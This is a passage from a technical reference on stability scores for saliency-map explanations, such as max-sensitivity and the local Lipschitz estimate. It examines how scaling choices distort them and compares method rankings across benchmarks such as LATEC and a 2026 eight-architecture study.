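They then replaced the maps with Gaussian noise and the predictions with uniform noise. Because these maps are unrelated to one another, the team expected a score of 1.0. Max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average-sensitivity was 0.010, which would normally suggest almost perfect stability. The team concluded that both scores are unreliable. They say the definition of locality hides the instability, because the scores include only perturbed images whose prediction stays within a threshold of the original.

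### Why the random maps scored so low

The scaling is a more likely cause. Two independent maps of 16,384 standard Gaussian values differ by about √(2 × 16,384) = 181. If the images have one channel and pixels from 0 to 255, with a root mean square of 128, each image has a norm of 128 × √16,384 = 16,384. Dividing the change in the map by this norm gives 181 / 16,384 = 0.011, the score the team reported (calculation made for this reference).

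This is an inference, because the team's published account of the test doesn't make clear which library they used, what it divided by or how they scaled the pixels. Some circumstantial evidence supports the first two assumptions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used Quantus in their study of faithfulness scores, and Hedström and colleagues, who also used Quantus, give a formula for max-sensitivity that divides by the norm of the input image. The pixel range is less certain. The backgrounds came from 5,640 texture photographs, which people often store with values from 0 to 255, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the stripes in a simpler version of the dataset as having values of 0 and 1.

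The reported numbers also fit the scaling explanation better than the locality explanation. If the software discarded perturbed images whose prediction changed, the remaining maps would still be unrelated and differ by just as much. If it counted the discarded images as zero change, the average would be far below the maximum, unless it discarded nearly all or nearly none of them. The average and maximum are almost equal, as expected for random maps with so many values.

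The scores also had a standard deviation of 0.003, more than a quarter of their mean. The distance between two random maps of this size varies by only about 0.5% (calculated for this reference), so something else must have varied. Differences in brightness between the texture photographs would explain the spread in scores if the software divided by the norm of the image.

Dividing all the pixels by 255 and repeating the random-map test could distinguish between the two explanations. The score should rise from 0.011 to about 2.8 if the scaling is responsible, but hardly change if locality is.

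The expected value of 1.0 doesn't follow from the formula under any of the usual conventions. For these maps, the correct result would be about 181 without scaling and 1.41 under map-norm scaling. The team passes a score if the expected value lies inside the score's confidence interval, so software that correctly returned 1.41 for unrelated maps would also fail.

If the software did divide by an image norm of 16,384, the tree's perfect result is weak evidence that its maps are stable. Suppose the scores in each tree map are positive and add up to 1. Two such maps can differ by at most 1.41, so the largest possible result would be 1.41 / 16,384, or 0.00009, which rounds to 0.000 (calculation made for this reference). The tree would have got a perfect result even if noise had moved its map to completely different pixels.

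The two tests also cover only the extremes, a map that shouldn't change and one that changes completely. A model whose output is half the sum of the squared pixels provides a check between them. Its plain gradient is the image itself, so adding noise to the image changes the map by exactly that noise. The local Lipschitz estimate must be 1 for every perturbation, and max-sensitivity without scaling must equal the norm of the largest perturbation tried. For uniform noise of up to 0.02 on an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, max-sensitivity divided by the norm of the original map should be about 0.023 (calculations made for this reference).

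### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues test scores without needing correct maps. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks whether a score stays about the same after a change too small to matter and whether it responds to a change that disrupts the prediction. They call the first property noise resilience and the second adversary reactivity.

The tests change either the image or the model. A minor change must leave the predicted class the same, and a disruptive one must alter it. For images, a minor change might add uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001, and a disruptive one might add noise between 0 and 1. For models, the tests multiply every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of, for example, 0.001 for a minor change and 2 for a disruptive one.

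MetaQuantus then calculates four numbers between 0 and 1:

- After a minor change, the average p-value from a test of whether the scores have shifted. A high value means no detectable shift.
- After a disruptive change, 1 minus that average p-value. A high value means a clear shift.
- After a minor change, the share of ranks that stay the same when the score ranks the explanation methods for each image.
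- After a disruptive change, the share of scores that get worse, which for a stability score means higher.

The overall result is the mean of the four measures. Hedström and colleagues checked the procedure with two useless scores. One always returned the same values whatever the maps, so it got 1 for both resilience measures, 0 for both reactivity measures and 0.5 overall. The other returned unrelated random values and got about 0.31 overall. An overall result of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than the constant score's 0.5.

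Even a good stability score can't reach 1 on this measure if it draws new random perturbations each time, because when nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate mostly scored between 0.45 and 0.58, which is about the best they could get. Their highest expected overall result is about 0.875 (calculated for this reference).

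The table gives the results averaged over the tests on images and models, along with the share of scores that got worse after a disruptive change. Customised MNIST consists of handwritten digits pasted onto small colour photographs. All the networks were convolutional, and each score used 10 random perturbations.

| Dataset | Score | Overall | Worse after disrupting the model | Worse after disrupting the image |
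|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.446 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 0.431 | 0.498 |
| MNIST | Max-sensitivity | 0.649 | 0.726 | 0.011 |
| MNIST | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.789 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Max-sensitivity | 0.639 | 0.501 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.661 |
| Customised MNIST | Max-sensitivity | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
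| Customised MNIST | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.697 | 0.609 | 0.685 |

Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate behaved almost identically when the model changed, but very differently when the image did. Heavy noise in the image almost always lowered max-sensitivity, making the maps appear more stable. Dividing by the norm of the image would have this effect, because noise between 0 and 1 makes the image brighter. For a typical MNIST digit on a 0-to-1 scale, the noise multiplies the norm by about 2.3 (calculation made for this reference), so max-sensitivity would fall by more than half if the maps changed by the same amount as before. This problem doesn't arise when the model is disrupted, because the image's norm stays the same, or with the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides by the size of the perturbation.

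This one result accounts for the whole advantage of the local Lipschitz estimate. If max-sensitivity had matched it in the last column, max-sensitivity would have scored slightly higher overall on all four datasets (calculation made for this reference). Max-sensitivity was better at keeping the explanation methods in the same order after a minor change. On MNIST, for example, it left 80% of ranks unchanged, compared with 74% for the local Lipschitz estimate. The MetaQuantus results are therefore not a good reason to prefer the Lipschitz formula, but they do show a drawback of input-norm scaling.

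It's also debatable whether a stability score should get worse when noise swamps the image. For the plain gradient of a linear model, the correct stability score is 0 both before and after the noise is added. A correctly calculated score would therefore get 0 on both reactivity measures, the same result as a useless score that never changes. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that scores may not always change in the direction they assume, and that a reliable score isn't necessarily valid.

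Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, make the same distinction between reliability and validity, using ideas from psychological testing. They treat each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the rankings agree. Alpha is 1 if all the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are random. They apply it to scores that measure whether a saliency map highlights the right picture in a grid of four. One of these scores is called sensitivity, but it means recall and is unrelated to max-sensitivity.

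The same statistic would show whether a stability ranking from one set of images is likely to hold for new ones, but not whether the ranking is any good, because a score that ranked a fixed blob first for every image could get a perfect alpha.

### A check with three maps

Before scoring a real explanation method, users can test their software in a few minutes with two dummy explanation functions and one change to the noise.

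1. **A constant map.** Write an explanation function that returns the same array for every input. Every score should be exactly 0. Fill the array with a mixture of positive and negative values, because an array of zeros may cause a division by zero, and an array of positive values won't reveal that the software takes absolute values of only one of the two maps. A score above 0 usually means that the software processes the original and new maps differently.

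2. **A random map.** Write a function that returns new standard Gaussian values every time the software calls it, without fixing the seed. The score should match the chance level for the scaling in use.

3. **A repeat on the unchanged input.** Use the real explanation method, but set the noise to zero. A deterministic method should score 0, apart from tiny rounding errors. A method that uses random samples should give its noise floor. A large score from a deterministic method may mean that the network is still in training mode, in which some layers switch units off at random. The local Lipschitz estimate can't use this check directly, because the distance between the inputs is zero, so look at the change in the map instead.

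The next table gives the expected results for the random map, calculated for this reference. The calculations assume a 224-by-224 colour image with a typical pixel value of half the maximum, and a signed map with one score for each of the 150,528 input values.

| What the software does | Expected score for the random map |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 549 |
| Divides by the norm of the original map, as Captum does | 1.41 |
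| Divides each map by its largest absolute value, as attribench does | About 120 |
| Divides by the norm of the image, pixels from 0 to 1 | 2.8 |
| Divides by the norm of the image, pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.011 |
| Divides by the norm of the perturbation, uniform noise of up to 0.02 | 122 |

If the software divides by something unknown, the random map can help identify it. The change between two of these maps has a norm of about 549, so dividing 549 by the score gives the size of the denominator. Quantus users can run this test with the default settings to find out which array their version divides by. The options for absolute values and normalisation need to be off, because both change the expected score.

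## How rankings compare between scores and between architectures

Researchers often use stability scores to rank explanation methods. A ranking is a useful guide for choosing a method only if similar scores and other networks would give roughly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. For n methods without ties, let d be the difference between a method's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

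The rank correlations below were calculated for this reference from published tables, except where a study is credited. Random orderings of 11 methods have an average correlation of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a value of 0.2 is little evidence of agreement.

### When two scores must agree

When max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate use the same random perturbations, maps and norm, they rank methods in nearly the same order for a large photograph, because the random noise has almost the same length in every draw. Two methods can swap places only if the largest changes in their maps differ proportionally less than the noise lengths do.

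For uniform noise on d input values, the length of the noise vector varies by roughly 45% divided by √d. That is about 0.1% for a 224-by-224 colour image, 5% for a table with 92 features and 22% for one with four (calculations made for this reference). The two scores can therefore disagree more easily on tables with few features than on photographs.

Even on photographs, max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate can rank methods differently if only one of them uses scaled maps. Suppose noise of length 4.48 changes method A's map by 10 and method B's map by 1, and the original maps have norms of 50 and 2. With map-norm scaling, max-sensitivity is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A looks more stable. If the Lipschitz estimate uses the unscaled maps, it is 2.2 for A and 0.22 for B, so B looks more stable (calculations made for this reference).

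The scores can also disagree if they use different radii or if the software draws new noise for each one, particularly with only a few samples. A deliberate search removes the guarantee, because it can find inputs so close to the original that even a small change in the map gives a large ratio.

Average-sensitivity and max-sensitivity agree for a different reason. If a saliency map responds to many directions in the input, every random perturbation changes it by a similar amount, so the mean and maximum changes are close for every method. The two scores diverge when a map stays the same under most perturbations but occasionally changes sharply.

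### Agreement in the LATEC benchmark

LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is the largest source of evidence on how stability scores compare. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 scores to images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which describe a shape as a set of points in space. For each type of data, it uses three datasets and three networks (two convolutional and one transformer). For each score, the team took the median result for every combination of dataset and network, averaged these medians and ranked the methods.

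The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94 on images and 0.99 on both volumes and point clouds. The biggest difference was on images, where Grad-CAM ranked 8th by the Lipschitz estimate but 12th by max-sensitivity. Variation in the length of the noise is too small to explain a drop of four places unless several methods were almost tied. The two scores probably also differed in their scaling, noise or samples.

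Max-sensitivity agreed much less with the other scores for images:

| Score compared with max-sensitivity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.94 |
| Concentration of the map (mean rank on three complexity scores) | 0.58 |
| Infidelity | 0.33 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.0 |
| Relative input, output and representation stability | 0.0 |
| Continuity | −0.26 |

Continuity and the three relative scores are also meant to measure stability, so choosing between them and max-sensitivity matters far more than choosing between max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate. The three relative scores agreed with one another at 0.99 or above, as expected if they divide by the same denominator for every method.

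Small values in the maps may explain much of the disagreement. Concentrated maps have many values near zero, which inflate the percentage changes in the relative scores. Concentration had a correlation of −0.60 with relative representation stability and 0.58 with max-sensitivity. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which had the most concentrated maps of all 17 methods, ranked 6th on max-sensitivity and 15th on all three relative scores.

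Klein and colleagues also tested whether scores meant to measure the same property (faithfulness, stability or complexity) agreed more than random rankings would. They ran the test for each method on every combination of dataset and network. The ranks varied significantly less than random ones in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM), but in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP.

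The max-sensitivity rankings of the 17 methods were almost the same on images and volumes, with a correlation of 0.94. Between images and point clouds, the correlation was only 0.33 for the 14 methods that apply to both, mainly because three attention methods rose from the middle of the ranking to the top.

### Agreement on documents and tables of data

*DocXEval*, a more recent study, compares max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity for 13 explanation methods on four transformers that classify documents, label words in forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. It computes both scores with ten perturbations, a radius of 0.02 and the Frobenius norm, and they rank the methods similarly. The study reports correlations for faithfulness and complexity scores, but not for the two sensitivity scores.

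In *DocXEval*, Attention Rollout was the most stable method, followed by raw attention (the attention weights without Rollout's multiplication across layers), Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. The four most faithful methods were, in order, Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients. Feature ablation replaces one group of features at a time with a neutral value and measures the change in output. Raw attention ranked second on both stability and faithfulness, but Attention Rollout was not among the four most faithful methods.

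In *DocXEval*'s statistical tests, many differences in rank were too small to distinguish from chance. Infidelity was nearly useless for ranking because it gave almost the same value for every method except the two based on attention. *DocXEval* computed infidelity with random noise instead of removing whole features, so this result may not apply to other versions of the score.

Average-sensitivity and max-sensitivity can disagree on tabular data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. They explained logistic regression and two models that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. They divided the results into 20 groups by the models' accuracy (F1 score) and by whether all three models classified an example correctly or all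 three got it wrong.

Average-sensitivity and max-sensitivity ranked LIME and feature ablation in opposite orders in 10 of the 20 groups, with feature ablation having the lower average-sensitivity but the higher max-sensitivity. For example, among correctly classified examples with an F1 score of 95% to 100%, average-sensitivity was 0.078 for feature ablation and 0.374 for LIME, while max-sensitivity was 1.48 for feature ablation and 0.34 for LIME.

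Decision trees are a plausible cause of the difference between the average and maximum rankings. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so a small perturbation often leaves the feature-ablation map unchanged but sometimes changes it abruptly. If one perturbation in 20 changes the map by 1 and the rest change nothing, the average is 0.05 and the maximum is 1. A method whose map changes by 0.13 every time would score worse on the average but much better on the maximum (calculation made for this reference).

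However, the two scores cannot have used the same perturbations and scaling. In four groups, LIME's average-sensitivity was higher than its max-sensitivity, which is impossible if both are computed from the same changes. The maximum of 20 changes also can't be more than 20 times their average, but feature ablation's max-sensitivity was about 27 times its average-sensitivity in one group and 48 times in another (12.798 against 0.268). Some of the reversed orders may therefore come from differences in samples or settings.

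LIME had the lowest max-sensitivity in all 20 groups and the worst faithfulness estimate in 19 of them. Feature ablation usually had by far the best faithfulness estimate, partly because the test, like the method, replaces features and measures the change in output. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity favours feature ablation.

### A comparison across eight architectures

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues has the most detailed stability results for different architectures. They used 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that marks the exact outline of each object. All images were 224 by 224 pixels, and every method explained the class that the network predicted. They computed max-sensitivity from three perturbed copies per image, with a single random seed.

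The eight networks were a convolutional ResNet-50, the standard transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. Swin-B limits attention to local windows. PVT-v2 lets each token attend to a reduced set of tokens, and MaxViT-S uses attention both within small blocks and across a widely spaced grid. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention, and the two EfficientViT networks use linear attention. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences between them may partly reflect size. Nishankar and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about which methods fail, not about the size of each effect.

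Eleven methods run on all eight networks. The table gives their mean max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) and orders them by mean rank across the networks, which was calculated for this reference. B1 and B2 are the two EfficientViT networks. GradientSHAP is another name for Expected Gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT | B1 | B2 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
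| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 4.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 1.68 | 5.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 5.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 6.0 |
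| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 6.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 7.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 8.3 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 3.18 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 9.9 |

The other two methods ran only on ViT-B/16. Attention Rollout scored 0.09, though its maps were nearly flat. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, scored 0.93.

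### What the significance tests establish

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each of eight networks and used a Friedman test to check whether the mean ranks differed by more than chance would explain. For max-sensitivity, they did (p = 0.0003 after correction for testing five scores). A follow-up Nemenyi test treats two methods as different only if their mean ranks are at least 5.34 apart. By that standard, RISE is more stable than GradientSHAP and LIME. SmoothGrad is also more stable than both, and Grad-CAM is more stable than LIME (calculated for this reference). The test can't separate most other pairs because eight networks provide too little data.

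A significant Friedman result does not mean that rankings transfer well between networks. The test statistic also determines the mean rank correlation over all pairs of networks. With 11 methods and eight networks,

mean rank correlation = (Friedman statistic / 10 − 1) / 7

For max-sensitivity, the statistic is 36.8, which gives (36.8 / 10 − 1) / 7 = 0.38. The table gives the results of this formula for all five scores. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object.

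| Score | Friedman statistic | Corrected p-value | Mean rank correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | below 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity | 36.8 | below 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Pointing game | 34.6 | below 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | 1.0 | −0.02 |

Nishankar and colleagues report only the pointing-game figure of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48) and use it as their main evidence that rankings transfer weakly. The pointing game measures how well maps locate objects, but the figure for stability is about the same.

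Max-sensitivity also had no consistent relationship with faithfulness. Its correlation with the faithfulness estimate was 0.71 on ResNet-50 but −0.39 on PVT-v2, with a mean of 0.27 across the eight networks. A team that tested only ResNet-50 might conclude that stable methods tend to be faithful, but the PVT-v2 result is some evidence of the opposite.

### How well the ResNet-50 ranking transfers

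The mean of 0.38 combines pairs of networks that agree closely with pairs that hardly agree. The next table compares each network's stability ranking with ResNet-50's. Its last column leaves out Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and VarGrad, the methods whose ranks change most.

| Architecture compared with ResNet-50 | All 11 methods | The other eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
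| Swin-B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| Mean over all 28 pairs of networks | 0.38 | 0.77 |

The ResNet-50 ranking largely holds on MobileViT-v2, PVT-v2 and, apart from VarGrad, Swin-B, but not on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM++ falls from first to last. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers therefore doesn't fully explain why rankings change.

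Leaving out the three methods raises the mean correlation from 0.38 to 0.77. Leaving out only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ raises it to 0.67. Removing the methods that disagree most will always make the rest look more consistent, so 0.77 is not a fair estimate of the correlation for a new set of methods. The increase does show that most of the disagreement comes from these three. SmoothGrad and RISE are among the four most stable methods on every network, and LIME is the least stable on five of the eight.

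ViT-B/16 remains the exception even without the three methods. The plain gradient and Input×Gradient rank much lower there than on ResNet-50, while Occlusion ranks much higher.

### Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, so Nishankar and colleagues looked for a cause in its formula. Where Grad-CAM takes a plain average of the gradient over each feature map, Grad-CAM++ gives every location its own weight:

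location weight = D₂ / (2D₂ + S × D₃)

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the feature map at that location, and S is the sum of the feature map. If the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, the weight becomes very large. They argue that this is more likely when every token attends to every other, because the second term then combines many contributions with different signs.

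The pattern of scores fits their account. Grad-CAM++ was about nine times less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, where attention is global, and six times less stable on MaxViT-S, which has some long-range attention. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, the two methods were almost equal. But Nishankar and colleagues reported no measurements of the denominator, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis. ViT-B/16 also differs in other ways, since it is the only one of the eight networks that predicts from a class token, and the team had to take its feature maps from a different kind of layer.

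The formula also needs adjusting to explain the contrast with ResNet-50, whose class score is a linear function of the last feature maps. D₂ and D₃ are therefore both zero, and the weight is 0/0. Grad-CAM++ avoids this in practice by differentiating the exponential of the class score, which turns the higher derivatives into powers of the ordinary gradient g. The weight then simplifies to 1 / (2 + S × g). If S × g moves from −1.9 to −1.99, the weight rises from 10 to 100 (calculation made for this reference).

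The explosion can't happen on ResNet-50. Its last feature maps come out of a ReLU, so S is never negative. Since Grad-CAM++ also uses only positive gradients, the weight is at most 1/2. Transformer feature maps usually contain negative values, which makes the explosion possible. But negative values alone don't explain why Grad-CAM++ stays stable on Swin-B, so the type of attention may still matter.

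### VarGrad on Swin-B

VarGrad's score of 73.5 on Swin-B is the highest in the benchmark and 86 times its score on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that noise makes tokens near the edge of an attention window cross into the next window, which makes their gradients jump.

The hypothesis can't be right as stated, because noise changes the brightness of pixels but doesn't move them. Swin assigns tokens to windows by position, so each token stays in the same window. Sudden jumps in the gradient should also have raised the scores of other methods, but on Swin-B the plain gradient scored 1.24 and SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies, scored 0.64. VarGrad also scored 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows.

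A simpler explanation is that VarGrad squares differences between gradients. If the gradients for a perturbed image are 8.6 times as large as the original ones but have the same pattern, VarGrad's map becomes about 74 (8.6²) times as large. Under map-norm scaling, its score would be about 73, while the plain gradient's would be 7.6 (calculated for this reference). A few images with very small original gradients could then dominate the mean. Nishankar and colleagues also note that a variance is prone to extreme values and that a handful of images probably dominate this mean.

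### Means, medians and a second implementation

Nishankar and colleagues reran both CAM methods on 100 images with new code to check whether a programming error had caused the Grad-CAM++ result. They reported medians as well as means. "Undefined" is the number of images for which Grad-CAM++ gave a constant map.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM median | Grad-CAM mean | Grad-CAM++ median | Grad-CAM++ mean | Undefined |
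|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 2.03 | 18.1 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 0.71 | 276 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 10 |

On EfficientViT-B1, Grad-CAM++ is nearly 200 times less stable than Grad-CAM by the mean score but slightly more stable by the median. One image with a score of about 23,000 accounts for almost all of the difference in means. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ does much worse than Grad-CAM by either measure, so a few extreme images don't fully explain the gap. The MaxViT-S figures are of little use because Grad-CAM++ produced a usable map for only 22 of the 100 images.

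The rerun also lowered the mean for ordinary Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, from 1.94 in the main benchmark to 0.27 with the new code. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the software and the choice of layer, but they describe the same layer for both runs. The software, or possibly the smaller set of images, is therefore the more likely cause.

Replacing this one value, 1.94, with 0.27 moves Grad-CAM from seventh to second on ViT-B/16 and raises the correlation between the ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 rankings from −0.14 to 0.08. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but the rankings no longer appear reversed.

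### Whether the stated scaling fits the scores

Nishankar and colleagues say that they took absolute values and rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring. If so, max-sensitivity can't exceed 224 for a 224-by-224 map. Such a map has 50,176 pixels, so two maps with values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √50,176 = 224. The score divides this difference by the original map's norm, which is at least 1 because at least one pixel equals 1.

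In the rerun, individual images scored 523 and about 23,000, well above the limit of 224. VarGrad's mean of 73.5 on Swin-B is also hard to reconcile with that limit. If the limit held, a handful of images could not have raised the mean that far, because even ten images scoring 224 would add only 2.2 to the mean of 1,000 images.

The sparseness results support the same conclusion. RISE scored between 0.02 and 0.04 on the eight networks. A map whose values follow a bell curve and run from 0 to 1, with the extremes about four standard deviations from the mean, should have a sparseness of about 0.14 (calculated for this reference). RISE's lower scores are more consistent with values that were all close to some positive level and were not rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

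The scores were therefore probably computed from maps without the stated rescaling, then divided by the norm of the original map. That would explain why methods with very different numerical ranges, such as LIME and the plain gradient, get scores of similar size. It would also explain the extreme values, because the norm of an unscaled map can be close to zero. Alternatively, the rescaling code may add a small number to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which would leave nearly constant maps with tiny values.

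If the software did use map-norm scaling, the highest scores mostly reflect changes in the size of the map. The change in a map can't exceed the sum of the two maps' norms, so a score of 523 means that the perturbed map's norm was at least 522 times the original's. A viewer might see little of this difference if each heatmap is stretched to fill the colour range. If both maps were scaled to norm 1, no score could exceed 2, and Grad-CAM++ and VarGrad might rank quite differently.

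### Two benchmarks with different conclusions

Klein and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion than Nishankar and colleagues, finding that rankings usually carry over from one architecture to another, with two exceptions. CAM methods varied more between architectures, possibly because the last layers of different networks represent different things. Layer-wise relevance propagation differed between convolutional networks and transformers, partly because it needs different rules for each.

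The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. CAM methods are also the main reason for the low correlations in the August 2026 benchmark, and LATEC's main comparison did not include VarGrad. LATEC used medians, which limit the effect of extreme images. It tested only one image transformer, similar in design to ViT-B/16, and no networks with windowed or linear attention. Its statement about transfer covers faithfulness and complexity as well as stability.

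The two benchmarks differ much more on which methods are stable. Eleven methods ran on every network in the August 2026 benchmark. LATEC includes eight of them, and the table ranks these eight by max-sensitivity in each study.

| Method | Rank in Klein and colleagues | Rank in Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 5 |
| Input×Gradient | 2 | 6 |
| Expected Gradients (GradientSHAP) | 3 | 7 |
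| Plain gradient | 4 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7 | 2 |
| LIME | 8 | 8 |

The correlation is −0.12. It is 0.05 when only the ResNet-50 results from Nishankar and colleagues are used, so the newer transformers do not explain the disagreement. The studies' findings on SmoothGrad also differ. It was the second most stable method in the August 2026 benchmark, but Klein and colleagues found that adding it did not substantially improve stability.

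Scaling could explain much of this. In LATEC, max-sensitivity favoured methods with concentrated maps, with a correlation of 0.58. In the August 2026 benchmark, it favoured methods with flat maps on all eight networks, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.96. Map-norm scaling would favour flat maps, while leaving it out favours concentrated ones. If so, recomputing both sets of scores with the same scaling should bring the two rankings much closer.
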